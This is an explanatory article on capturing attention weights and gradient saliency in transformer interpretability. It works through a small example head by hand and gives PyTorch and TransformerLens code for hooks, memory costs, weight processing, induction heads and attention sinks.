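# Captured attention weights and gradient saliency in transformer interpretability

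## How an attention head works, and three questions about what mattered

Captured attention weights and gradient saliency are two ways of scoring the part each token of a prompt played in a transformer's output. A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. As it processes text, its attention heads move information between tokens, and each head assigns a weight between zero and one to every token it reads from. Researchers can record these weights as the model runs. Gradient saliency scores a token by the derivative of the output with respect to a quantity tied to that token, such as the vector that represents it. Both kinds of score are displayed as heatmaps over the text, and the heatmaps can differ because they measure different things.

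### From tokens to logits

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a vector for each token, called the token's embedding. These vectors have 512 entries in the original transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the language models discussed here, each layer contains an attention block, in which several heads run in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

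Each head and MLP computes an update and adds it to the vector at a position rather than overwriting the vector. At any depth, the vector equals the embedding plus everything that heads and MLPs have added so far. Interpretability researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and their view of it comes largely from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. This produces the logits, one raw score per candidate for the next token, which a softmax function turns into probabilities. Since matrix multiplication distributes over addition, each logit is a sum. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this sum with one term for the embedding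 and one for every head and MLP. Models normalise the residual stream before they read from it, dividing by the standard deviation of its entries, so the logit splits into these separate terms only if one treats that divisor as a constant.

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute scale. Researchers therefore often explain the difference between two logits, such as the logit of the correct name minus that of a wrong one. The output quantity, $y$, is whatever single number they choose to explain.

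The forward pass computes logits from tokens. The backward pass starts at $y$ and applies the chain rule through the layers in reverse order. A single backward pass gives the derivative of $y$ with respect to every intermediate number that $y$ depends on. Developers use backward passes during training to adjust the model's parameters. Interpretability researchers keep the parameters fixed and study the derivatives with respect to embeddings and activations.

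### One head, step by step

Take one head and one position $i$, the query position, whose residual stream the head is about to update. Let $x_j$ be the (normalised) residual-stream vector at position $j$, written as a row. The head multiplies these vectors by three learned matrices to get a query for position $i$ and a key and a value for each source position $j$:

$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V.$$

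The query and the keys serve for matching. Their dot product, scaled down, is the attention score of source position $j$:

$$a_j = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},$$

where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The original transformer has $d_k = 64$, so the divisor is 8. If the entries of $q_i$ and $k_j$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance 64 and a standard deviation of 8, and the division brings that back to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added the divisor because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small. Anyone who reads those gradients as an explanation inherits the problem.

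A model that predicts the next token must not read ahead. The causal mask enforces this by setting $a_j$ to minus infinity for every position after $i$. The softmax then converts the scores into attention weights:

$$s_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{a_k}}.$$

Masked positions get a weight of exactly zero, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The remaining weights are positive and sum to one, so one can rise only if at least one other falls. The ratio of two weights depends only on the difference between their scores, $s_j / s_k = e^{a_j - a_k}$. People commonly use "attention" for both $a_j$ and $s_j$. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call $a_j$ a score and $s_j$ a weight. The distinction matters because the derivative with respect to one can be large while the derivative with respect to the other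 is close to zero. The weights for all query positions, stacked as rows, form the head's attention pattern.

What remains is the copying. The head takes the weighted sum of the values and maps it back to the width of the residual stream with an output matrix:

$$o = \Big( \sum_{j \le i} s_j v_j \Big) W_O.$$

The head adds $o$ to the residual stream at position $i$. The original paper instead describes joining the outputs of all eight heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Splitting that matrix into one block per head gives the same result, as Ferrando and colleagues point out, and lets researchers study each head separately.

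Substituting the definitions shows that a head has two parts:

$$a_j = \frac{x_i \, (W_Q W_K^{\top}) \, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad o = \sum_{j \le i} s_j \, x_j \, (W_V W_O).$$

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ occur only in the scores, so they determine where the head reads. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from there. Researchers call these parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The two circuits share no parameters. If one replaced $W_V$ with random numbers, every attention weight of that head would stay the same on a given prompt, but the head would write a meaningless vector into the residual stream.

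The two circuits also differ greatly in how easily a person can inspect them. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026), a paper on redesigning attention, treats the QK circuit as already legible because anyone can plot an attention pattern. It treats the OV circuit as opaque because a value vector is a dense list of numbers, with no reason for any entry to match something a human can name. This difference partly explains why attention heatmaps caught on. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, their design "could yield more interpretable models", and they illustrated the point with plots of attention weights.

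To connect the head to the output quantity, choose a readout direction $u$ in the residual stream. If $y$ is a difference between two logits, $u$ is the difference between the two corresponding columns of $W_U$. The part of $y$ that comes directly from this head is then

$$y = o \cdot u = \sum_{j \le i} s_j \, g_j, \qquad \text{with } g_j = (v_j W_O) \cdot u.$$

The value effect of position $j$, written $g_j$, is the derivative of $y$ with respect to $s_j$. When it is negative, reading from position $j$ lowers $y$. The product $s_j g_j$ is the contribution of position $j$, which is the amount that position adds to $y$ through this head. Ferrando and colleagues give the same product as the direct effect of one source position on a logit through one head.

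### The example head

A head with three source positions is enough to compare every measure by hand. The positions hold a start token, which many models place at the front of every text, followed by two ordinary tokens, B and C. The scores are logarithms of whole numbers so that their exponentials are whole numbers.

| Source position | Score $a_j$ | $e^{a_j}$ | Weight $s_j$ | Value effect $g_j$ |
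|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | ln 16 ≈ 2.77 | 16 | 16/20 = 0.80 | 0 |
| Token B | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 | 3 | 3/20 = 0.15 | 1 |
| Token C | 0 | 1 | 1/20 = 0.05 | 4 |

The exponentials add up to 20, which gives the weights, and the output quantity is

$$y = 0.80 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.35.$$

This example keeps the arithmetic short partly by holding the query fixed, so a change to a source position can reach $y$ only through its key or value. In a real model, changing token C would also change the query, because under a causal mask a row with three entries belongs to the third position, whose query comes from token C's own residual stream.

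The other simplification is that $y$ is a linear readout of this head alone. In a full model, the head's output also feeds later heads and MLPs, which can amplify, cancel or transform it before it reaches the logits, and other components write to the same logits directly. The 0.35 includes none of these effects, so any disagreement between measures on this head arises within the head itself.

### What "used" can mean

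Asking what the model used to produce its output can mean at least three things for a single head, and each requires a different procedure.

One question is which positions the head attended to. The answer is a row of the attention pattern. Interpretability libraries provide hooks, which are functions attached to points inside the model, to record these weights during a forward pass. Recording is an observation that doesn't change the run, and it leaves no doubt about the weights themselves.

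Another reading is how $y$ would respond to a tiny change. The answer is a derivative, and the researcher has to say with respect to what: an embedding, an attention weight or an attention score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) introduces image saliency maps as an "infinitesimal counterfactual evaluation", starting from the approximation

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + \delta e_i) - f(x)}{\delta}$$

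for a small step $\delta$ in the direction $e_i$ of one input. Its motive is cost. Removing each part of an input in turn requires a separate forward pass for every part and for every way of altering it, while the backward pass delivers all the derivatives together. The price is the restriction to changes of vanishing size.

The question may also be what $y$ would have been if the head had been unable to read token B, or had found another value vector there. Answering this requires an intervention, in which the researcher changes a quantity inside the model, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares the new $y$ with the old one. Two examples are attention knockout, which blocks a head from reading a position, and activation patching, which imports an activation from a run on another prompt. The researcher now chooses both the size of the change and the replacement. What would have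 happened "without token B" has no definite answer until the researcher specifies what replaces it.

These three readings resemble Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which ranks questions as associational, interventional or counterfactual. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to interpretability and insist that evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Recorded activations provide evidence only on the lowest rung, association. If certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request, they may cause the refusal, or an earlier layer may cause both. Only overwriting the activations can distinguish between the two.

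Gradients are harder to place on the ladder. Joshi and colleagues class them as associational evidence, on the grounds that gradient methods measure local sensitivity at one input without intervening on anything. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) instead treats gradients and perturbations as capturing the causal effect of an input on the output in one individual case, but warns that a partial derivative is a poor measure of one input's influence because it varies with the values of all the other inputs. The older paper seems right about what a gradient is, since the function a network computes is fully known and its derivative is the limit of smaller and smaller interventions. But the objection from Joshi and colleagues holds against how people tend to use gradients. They infer the effect of deleting a token, or the general importance of a word, from the slope at a single point. The derivative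 should therefore have its own place on the ladder, between observation and intervention.

Joshi and colleagues reserve the counterfactual rung, at the top of the ladder, for claims about one particular run. They hold that patching an activation does not settle such a claim unless the researcher also specifies what stays fixed. This is easy for the example head, where whatever the experimenter does not alter keeps its value and the softmax runs again on the scores. It takes more care in a model with dozens of layers.

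Confusing these questions appears to be common. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and compared the rung of each method with the rung implied by the claim's wording. About half the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence supported. This figure is rough because language models did most of the annotation, under human oversight, and inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors surely use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the result to unsettled terminology and do not take it as a sign that the findings are unreliable.

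### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap can also persuade people for reasons unrelated to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

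Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. They also construct a heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would trust the model more when the highlighted words looked sensible, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. So neither user performance nor human ratings of an explanation can measure faithfulness. If the bright tokens in an attention heatmap are the ones a reader would pick, that shows only that the heatmap is plausible.

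Faithfulness also depends on what the explanation claims. A correctly recorded row of attention weights accurately shows where a head read, but it may be wrong as a ranking of the tokens by their effect on the output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe one way to test such a ranking, which is to erase the highest-ranked tokens and check that the model's decision changes, then erase the lowest-ranked and check that it does not. They report, without endorsing it, the assumption behind such tests that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. This assumption already looks doubtful in an attention head, since the softmax makes every weight depend on all the scores. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore doubt that any method will be strictly faithful, and they propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, with some explanations good enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

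## Recording attention weights with hooks

A model normally computes an attention pattern, uses it to average the value vectors, and then frees the memory. To record the pattern, researchers have to run their own code before that happens. Most of them use PyTorch, a library for building and running neural networks, which provides hooks for this purpose.

### What a hook point does

PyTorch builds networks from modules and lets users register functions, called hooks, on each one. A forward hook runs after the module produces its output, and a backward hook runs when a gradient reaches the module during the backward pass. Both can access only what enters or leaves the module. This makes attention weights awkward to record, because an attention layer is often one large module that computes and discards them internally.

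TransformerLens, an open-source library that Neel Nanda created for studying the internals of language models, gets around this by inserting modules called `HookPoint`s. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a `HookPoint` as an identity module at a named place in the model. A tensor (an array of numbers with any number of axes) passes through it unchanged unless someone has registered a function there. If that function returns nothing, the run continues as before, but if it returns a tensor, the model uses the new one instead. Researchers use this to replace activations and test their causal effects.

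The mechanism fits into a few lines of plain PyTorch. This code builds the example head and places an identity module between the softmax and the weighted sum:

```python
import torch
from torch import nn

scores = torch.tensor([16., 3., 1.]).log().requires_grad_()
value_effects = torch.tensor([0., 1., 4.])
hook_pattern = nn.Identity()

hook_pattern.register_forward_hook(
    lambda module, inputs, output: print("weights", output.detach()))
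hook_pattern.register_full_backward_hook(
    lambda module, grad_in, grad_out: print("gradient", grad_out[0]))

weights = hook_pattern(scores.softmax(dim=0))
y = (weights * value_effects).sum()      # 0.35
y.backward()
```

The forward hook prints the weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the backward hook prints the value effects 0, 1 and 4. Both come from the same module in the same run, but the weights are a by-product of the forward pass, whereas the gradient doesn't exist until `y.backward()` computes it. Capture is therefore a way to access values, while gradient saliency is a computation whose result can be accessed the same way.

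### Capturing one layer

In TransformerLens, the function `run_with_cache` does the registering and the cleaning up. It runs the model on a prompt and returns the logits together with a cache, which works like a dictionary from hook names to tensors. The code below records one layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI:

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

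bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
tokens = bridge.to_tokens("The quick brown fox")

wanted = ["blocks.5.attn.hook_attn_scores", "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern",
          "blocks.5.attn.v.hook_out", "blocks.5.attn.o.hook_in"]
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=wanted)
pattern = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]
```

Without `names_filter`, the cache holds every activation in the model. The *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* also uses the argument `stop_at_layer`, which ends the forward pass early when only the first layers are needed. In that notebook, the layer-0 attention pattern for a 33-token sentence has the shape [12, 33, 33] (heads, query positions, source positions).

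Four tensors are enough to reconstruct what a head did. The sizes below are for GPT-2 small and a single prompt of $n$ tokens. The older names come from HookedTransformer, the library's previous interface.

| Tensor | Name after `blocks.5.attn.` | Older name | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | `hook_attn_scores` | `hook_attn_scores` | 12 × n × n |
| Attention pattern | `hook_pattern` | `hook_pattern` | 12 × n × n |
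| Values | `v.hook_out` | `hook_v` | n × 12 × 64 |
| Weighted sum of values | `o.hook_in` | `hook_z` | n × 12 × 64 |

The entry `pattern[..., h, i, j]` is the weight that head `h` gives to source position `j` when it updates query position `i`, counting from zero. The three dots stand for a possible batch axis, which numbers the prompts when several run together. They are useful because TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* gives the scores' shape with a batch axis and the pattern's without one. The weighted sum may also have its last two axes merged into one of length 768, so it is safest to print the shapes first. The head's output $o$ is the weighted sum for head `h` multiplied by that head's slice of the output matrix, `W_O[h]`.

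People easily swap the last two indices. In a LessWrong tutorial on the library, StefanHex blames the vocabulary, because a later token attends *to* an earlier one, while information moves *from* the earlier one to the later. He adds that anyone who finds scores around −100,000 has probably mixed up the indices. Such scores belong to positions that the causal mask hides. Two more checks take one line of code each. In an ordinary softmax head, every row of the pattern should sum to one, and the row multiplied by the head's values should reproduce the recorded weighted sum.

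Tokenization can also make a heatmap misleading. By default, `to_tokens` puts a start token in front of the text, even for models trained without one. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, it does this because heads tend to use position 0 as a resting place. A heatmap of the same sentence can therefore look quite different with and without the start token, which also shifts all the other tokens by one position. Labelling the axes with `to_str_tokens` makes the shift visible.

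While generating text, a model usually keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory and computes only the newest row of each attention pattern. Calling `generate` with `return_cache=True` runs the finished text through the model once more so that the cache contains complete patterns.

### TransformerBridge and HookedTransformer

Much published interpretability code loads models with `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`. That interface contained its own implementation of the transformer, and contributors had to fit every new model into it. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, the announcement of the April 2026 release, the maintainer Larson (2026) calls this the library's biggest pain point. Support for new models lagged, and any difference between the library's implementation and the one published by the model's developers could cause bugs.

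TransformerBridge, the default since version 3.0, keeps the model's original implementation. It wraps a model from Hugging Face, which hosts open models and publishes the Transformers library, in an adapter that adds hook points with uniform names. The release covered 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. HookedTransformer works throughout the 3.x versions, but Larson intends to remove it in the next major version.

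Most hook points have new names, although the one for the attention pattern is unchanged. For example, the hook point for the residual stream entering layer 0 was `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` and is now `blocks.0.hook_in`. The TransformerLens documentation is inconsistent about the old names. *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* describes them as available only after a call to `enable_compatibility_mode()`, whereas the migration guide presents them as working on any bridge. New code can avoid this problem by using the new names, which is also safer because Larson lists the old ones among the candidates for removal in version 4.

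Compatibility mode also transforms the model's weights, as HookedTransformer did on loading. A researcher who wants only the old names can pass `no_processing=True`. Someone reproducing an older result usually needs the transformation too, more because of its effect on the values than on the attention pattern.

### The gradient from the same hook point

To get the derivative of $y$ with respect to a pattern, register a backward hook at `hook_pattern` and start the backward pass from $y$. In this example, $y$ is the logit of " jumps" minus the logit of " runs" after "The quick brown fox":

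```python
name = "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"
weights, grads = {}, {}

def save_weights(tensor, hook):
    weights[hook.name] = tensor.detach().clone()

def save_grad(tensor, hook):
    grads[hook.name] = tensor.detach().clone()

good = bridge.to_single_token(" jumps")
bad = bridge.to_single_token(" runs")

with bridge.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(name, save_weights)],
                  bwd_hooks=[(name, save_grad)]):
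    logits = bridge(tokens)
    y = logits[0, -1, good] - logits[0, -1, bad]
    y.backward()
```

Afterwards, `weights` and `grads` hold two tensors of the same shape, with one derivative for each attention weight. These derivatives depend on how later layers use the head's output, so they match the value effects of the example head only when nothing follows the head.

PyTorch starts a backward pass only from a scalar (a single number) such as $y$. Calling `backward()` directly on the model's raw output raises an error because that output is a table of logits, with a row for every position and about 50,000 columns in GPT-2. For a batch of prompts, one can add up the logit differences and call `backward()` once. Prompts in a batch don't normally influence each other, so each prompt's slice of the gradient still comes only from its own logit difference.

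HookedTransformer's shortcut, `run_with_cache(..., incl_bwd=True)`, calls `backward()` and caches the gradients. It requires the model to output a scalar, such as the loss, and doesn't accept a custom scalar. The default loss averages the prediction error over all positions, so its gradient measures the sensitivity of that average rather than of one logit difference.

`run_with_hooks` runs the forward pass with temporary hooks and then removes them, before `backward()` is called. According to the TransformerLens reference page for the underlying class, *transformer_lens.HookedRootModule module*, users of backward hooks should set `reset_hooks_end=False` and keep the hooks until `backward()` has finished. The short backward-hook example on the library's main hooks page omits this step. The `with` block above avoids the problem because the backward pass runs inside it.

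The demo notebook turns gradients off in its setup to save memory, so anyone who copies those lines will get an error from `y.backward()`. A saving function should return nothing, because returning a modified gradient changes every gradient that PyTorch computes after it. `backward()` also stores a gradient for each of the model's parameters, and these take up memory until `bridge.zero_grad()` clears them.

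A gradient can reach the pattern only if the recorded tensor lies on the path to the output. In GPT-2 it does, because TransformerLens' *joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) computes the scores, passes them through a hook point, applies the softmax and the pattern hook, and multiplies the result by the values. Other architectures may differ. The general attention class in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.attention module* calls Hugging Face's code for the whole calculation and hooks only the inputs and outputs. If a pattern recorded that way is a side output, the record is still accurate, but no gradient will flow through it and editing it won't change the model's output. To test for this, one can replace the pattern with zeros and check whether the logits change.

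### Hugging Face's own option and fused kernels

Researchers who need only the attention weights don't need TransformerLens. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes an optional `attentions` field in the object that Transformers models return. Setting `output_attentions=True` fills this field with one tensor per layer. The field doesn't include the pre-softmax scores or the value vectors, so researchers need a hook to record those.

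On many models, this option conflicts with the way attention runs by default. The straightforward method stores the full matrices of scores and weights while computing the head's output. Fused kernels such as FlashAttention instead process small blocks of keys and values in one pass. For each query, they keep only a running sum of the exponentials and a running weighted sum of the values, and they discard each block's scores.

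The example head shows why this is enough. Suppose the kernel reads the start token and token B as one block. The exponentials add up to 16 + 3 = 19, and the weighted sum of the value effects is 16 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. Token C then brings these to 20 and 7, and 7/20 = 0.35. The kernel has found $y$ without ever storing the weights 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. (Real kernels work with value vectors and also subtract the largest score so far, to keep the exponentials from overflowing.)

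Since the pattern is never in memory, there is nothing for a hook to catch. A user trying to speed up the speech recognition model Whisper ran into this in *Help me understand output_attentions*, a post on Hugging Face's forum: the code for both fast methods rejected `output_attentions`. Behaviour has varied between models and versions of the library, so it is safer to choose the slow method explicitly. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documents the argument for this:

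```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM

model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "openai-community/gpt2", attn_implementation="eager")
out = model(tokens, output_attentions=True)
out.attentions[5]        # layer 5: [batch, head, query, source]
```

One can also pass a model loaded this way to `boot_transformers` through its `hf_model` argument. Gradients with respect to the embeddings don't have this limitation, because fused kernels are used in training and so support the backward pass. Input saliency can therefore run at full speed, and only derivatives with respect to individual scores and weights need the slow method.

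### Memory

A pattern has one entry for every pair of positions, so its size grows with the square of the text's length. For GPT-2 small at its full context of 1,024 tokens, with four bytes per number, the patterns of all layers take

$$12 \text{ layers} \times 12 \text{ heads} \times 1{,}024^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 604 \text{ MB}.$$

Storing the attention weights from a model with 32 layers of 32 heads takes about 2.2 TB for a 32,768-token input, at two bytes per number. Recording the attention scores as well doubles this.

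Often the question concerns only the last position, where the model predicts the next token. A hook can then keep a single row per head:

```python
rows = {}
def keep_last_row(pattern, hook):
    rows[hook.name] = pattern[..., -1, :].detach().clone()
```

For the larger model, this cuts the record to 67 MB. The `clone()` call is necessary because a PyTorch slice is a view, which would keep the whole pattern in memory. Even with this hook, the slow method must build each layer's full pattern before the hook discards most of it, and at 32,768 tokens one layer's pattern takes 69 GB. At such lengths, it is better to record the queries and keys, whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens, and compute the desired row from them. Many recent models encode position by rotating the queries and keys after the point where the bridge records them, so the calculation must include that rotation.

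Cache filters save less memory when gradients are on, because PyTorch stores the attention pattern of every layer that leads to $y$ for the backward pass, regardless of what the cache is set to keep. A prompt that fits easily in memory during capture may therefore exceed it with gradients enabled.

### Models that depart from the textbook head

In grouped-query attention, which many newer models use to save memory, several query heads share one key head and one value head. A layer with 32 query heads and 8 value heads has 32 attention patterns but only 8 sets of values. TransformerLens repeats each value head for consecutive query heads, so query heads 12 to 15 all read from value head 3, and editing that value head affects all four. Pairing pattern 13 with value head 13 is therefore a mistake, and it may not raise an error.

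OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models give each head an extra learned score that belongs to no token. This score enters the softmax denominator, so the weights on the actual tokens sum to less than one. The models also can't use PyTorch's built-in attention function, one of the fast methods, because the extra term requires access to the scores before the softmax, as Hugging Face's *gpt oss* notes.

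Some models have layers without softmax attention. Mamba layers, for instance, carry information forward in a fixed-size state that they update at each token. Hybrid models mix such layers with attention layers. The bridge's `layer_types()` function lists each layer's type, which should be checked before running a loop that reads an attention pattern from every layer. For Mamba-2, TransformerLens can calculate an "effective attention" matrix for comparison with transformers, but its entries aren't shares of a head's attention because they come from a different formula and can be negative.

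### Weight processing

Compatibility mode rewrites the model's weights without changing its predictions, apart from rounding errors. It moves the learned scale of each normalisation layer into the matrix that follows. It subtracts the average from each component's output, which the next normalisation would do anyway. It also centres the unembedding so that the logits average zero, which doesn't change the differences between them.

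The first of these steps matters when projecting a head's output onto a readout direction $u$, because the columns of $W_U$ are the right directions only if they already include the final scale. The developers warn that attributions computed from the raw weights are wrong.

Compatibility mode also moves value biases, the constants that some models, including GPT-2, add to every value vector, into the layer's output bias. It can do this because a head's attention weights sum to one, so the bias contributes the same total amount however the attention is distributed. Suppose the example head had a value bias that raised every value effect by 1. Before processing, the effects would be 1, 2 and 5, and the contributions would be 0.80, 0.30 and 0.25, with the start token contributing by far the most. After processing, the contributions are 0, 0.15 and 0.20, and token C contributes the most. The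 attention weights and the prediction are identical in both cases. A published ranking of contributions, or of gradients multiplied by attention weights, therefore means little unless the researchers state whether they used the processed or unprocessed model weights.

Compatibility mode changes the weights in place, so undoing it requires reloading the model, and the developers advise against calling it twice. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLPs, need extra care because a tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different MLP. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in the logits of Mixtral, one such model, when it runs in half precision.

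### Leftover hooks

A hook stays on the model until someone removes it. If a researcher registers a faulty hook by hand and then registers a corrected version, both will run from then on. The temporary hooks of `run_with_hooks` can also remain if an error stops the function before it cleans up. Later runs then return slightly different numbers without warning, because the leftover hooks alter a model that the researcher meant only to record. Calling `reset_hooks()` before each experiment prevents most of these accidents, although the user may need to explicitly remove hooks marked as permanent.

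### Other tools and the need for open weights

The main alternative to TransformerLens is nnsight, a library that reads and edits activations in PyTorch models using the names in the models' own code. This makes it more general, but users have to find where each architecture keeps its attention weights, and fused kernels make those weights unavailable to nnsight too. Orchestra Research's *transformer-lens*, a third-party guide, recommends nnsight for non-transformer models and for very large models, which nnsight can run remotely on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts open models for research.

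All of these tools need the model's weights, either on the researcher's own machine or on a host that permits hooks. Companies that offer a model only through a commercial interface return text and at most the probabilities of a few tokens, so nobody outside the company can record the model's attention patterns or compute its gradients.

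## What attention weights show and what they leave out

A row of an attention pattern gives the exact proportions in which a head mixed the value vectors of its source positions, for one query position on one input. The example head mixed 80% start token, 15% token B and 5% token C. These proportions require no interpretation, since the model multiplied the value vectors by these numbers.

Captured attention weights are most useful for ruling out positions as sources of a head's output. A head copies nothing from a position whose weight is zero, and a position with a tiny weight can have a large effect on the head's output only if its value vector is unusually large. These conclusions cover only what the head reads directly from that position. Another head may have read the same position, or an earlier layer may have moved its information to a position that this head did read.

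### Previous-token and induction heads

Some heads produce such regular patterns that researchers have named them. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the position just before the query, which appears as a stripe one step below the diagonal of the heatmap. An induction head helps the model repeat sequences. If the text contains A followed by B, and A comes up again, the head attends to the earlier B and the model predicts B.

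An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with a second "Aunt". The induction head has to attend to "Sally", but matching tokens directly would lead it to the first "Aunt". A previous-token head therefore writes into the residual stream at "Sally" that the preceding token was "Aunt", and the induction head's query matches that information.

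Anthropic researchers described this mechanism in 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Olsson and colleagues then linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt (recounted in Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2026, *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*).

The usual test for induction is a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Random text has no grammar or meaning, so a head that consistently finds the right position must be using the repetition. The induction score is the average weight that the head puts on the position it should read from:

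```python
n = 50
name = "blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"
start = torch.tensor([[bridge.tokenizer.bos_token_id]])
half = torch.randperm(50_000)[:n].unsqueeze(0)    # n different tokens
tokens = torch.cat([start, half, half], dim=1)

_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=[name])
stripe = cache[name].diagonal(offset=-(n - 1), dim1=-2, dim2=-1)
score = stripe[..., -n:].mean(dim=-1)             # one number per head
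```

Each token at position $i$ in the second copy also occurs at $i - 50$, and the token after that earlier occurrence is at $i - 49$. The code averages the attention weights from $i$ to $i - 49$ across the second copy. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spreads its weight evenly would score about 0.014.

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) call this number the prefix score and reserve "induction score" for the same average over ordinary text. They used the induction score to search Claude 3.5 Haiku for induction heads. Those in early layers often copied literally, while those in the middle layers matched more loosely. At the end of "gleam", one head attended to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme. Both scores miss such cases because they count only exact token repeats.

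A name based on a pattern can also be too narrow. Luger and colleagues examined a head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. On a broader sample, it also linked the pieces of long words and the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. The label "years" was itself slightly too broad, because the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, which the researchers found by trying each year in a fixed prompt.

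Attention patterns carry information about whether a model's output will be correct. Katzy and colleagues trained an image model on 72 million attention patterns from StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code. From the patterns alone, they could predict whether StarCoder2 would complete a piece of Java correctly, with 55% to 70% accuracy depending on the task. This is evidence of an association, and it is fairly weak at the lower end of that range. They also removed attention heads that this analysis had singled out. Removing a few raised accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse.

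### The values

An attention pattern leaves out what the head copied. For the example head, multiplying each weight by its value effect reverses the ranking:

| Source position | Weight $s_j$ | Value effect $g_j$ | Contribution $s_j g_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Token B | 0.15 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Token C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 |

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) measured how much the values matter in BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. Using 992 Wikipedia passages, it compared each weight $s_j$ with the length of the vector that the head adds for that position, $\lVert s_j v_j W_O \rVert$. Within a head, the length of the transformed value vector, $\lVert v_j W_O \rVert$, typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average, so the weights were not badly misleading for most tokens.

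BERT places a separator token after each passage, and many heads give it a great deal of weight. Kobayashi and colleagues found that separators with large weights tended to have short value vectors, so they added little to the output. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, compared with −0.34 for the classification token at the start, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

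In BERT, rarer words had longer value vectors (rank correlation 0.75), but a word's frequency was almost unrelated to its attention weight (0.06). The weights alone therefore don't show that BERT treats a common word like "the" differently from a rare noun.

In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues used both measures to guess which German word each English word came from. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights and 25.0% with vector lengths. This is weaker evidence than the BERT results because people made the reference alignments, so the test measures agreement with human judgement, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

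A vector's length also doesn't measure its contribution to $y$, since even a long vector adds nothing if it is at right angles to the readout direction. The length also depends on whether the value vector includes the value bias. Kobayashi and colleagues include it, and TransformerLens's compatibility mode moves it out.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an example of an attention sink, a position that receives much weight although its value vector adds little. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first position. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted the heads that gave this position an average weight above 0.3. On ordinary text, 99% of heads did so in LLaMA 3 8B, 97% in Mistral-7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. Even random tokens produced sinks in most heads, so the sink depends little on the first word's meaning.

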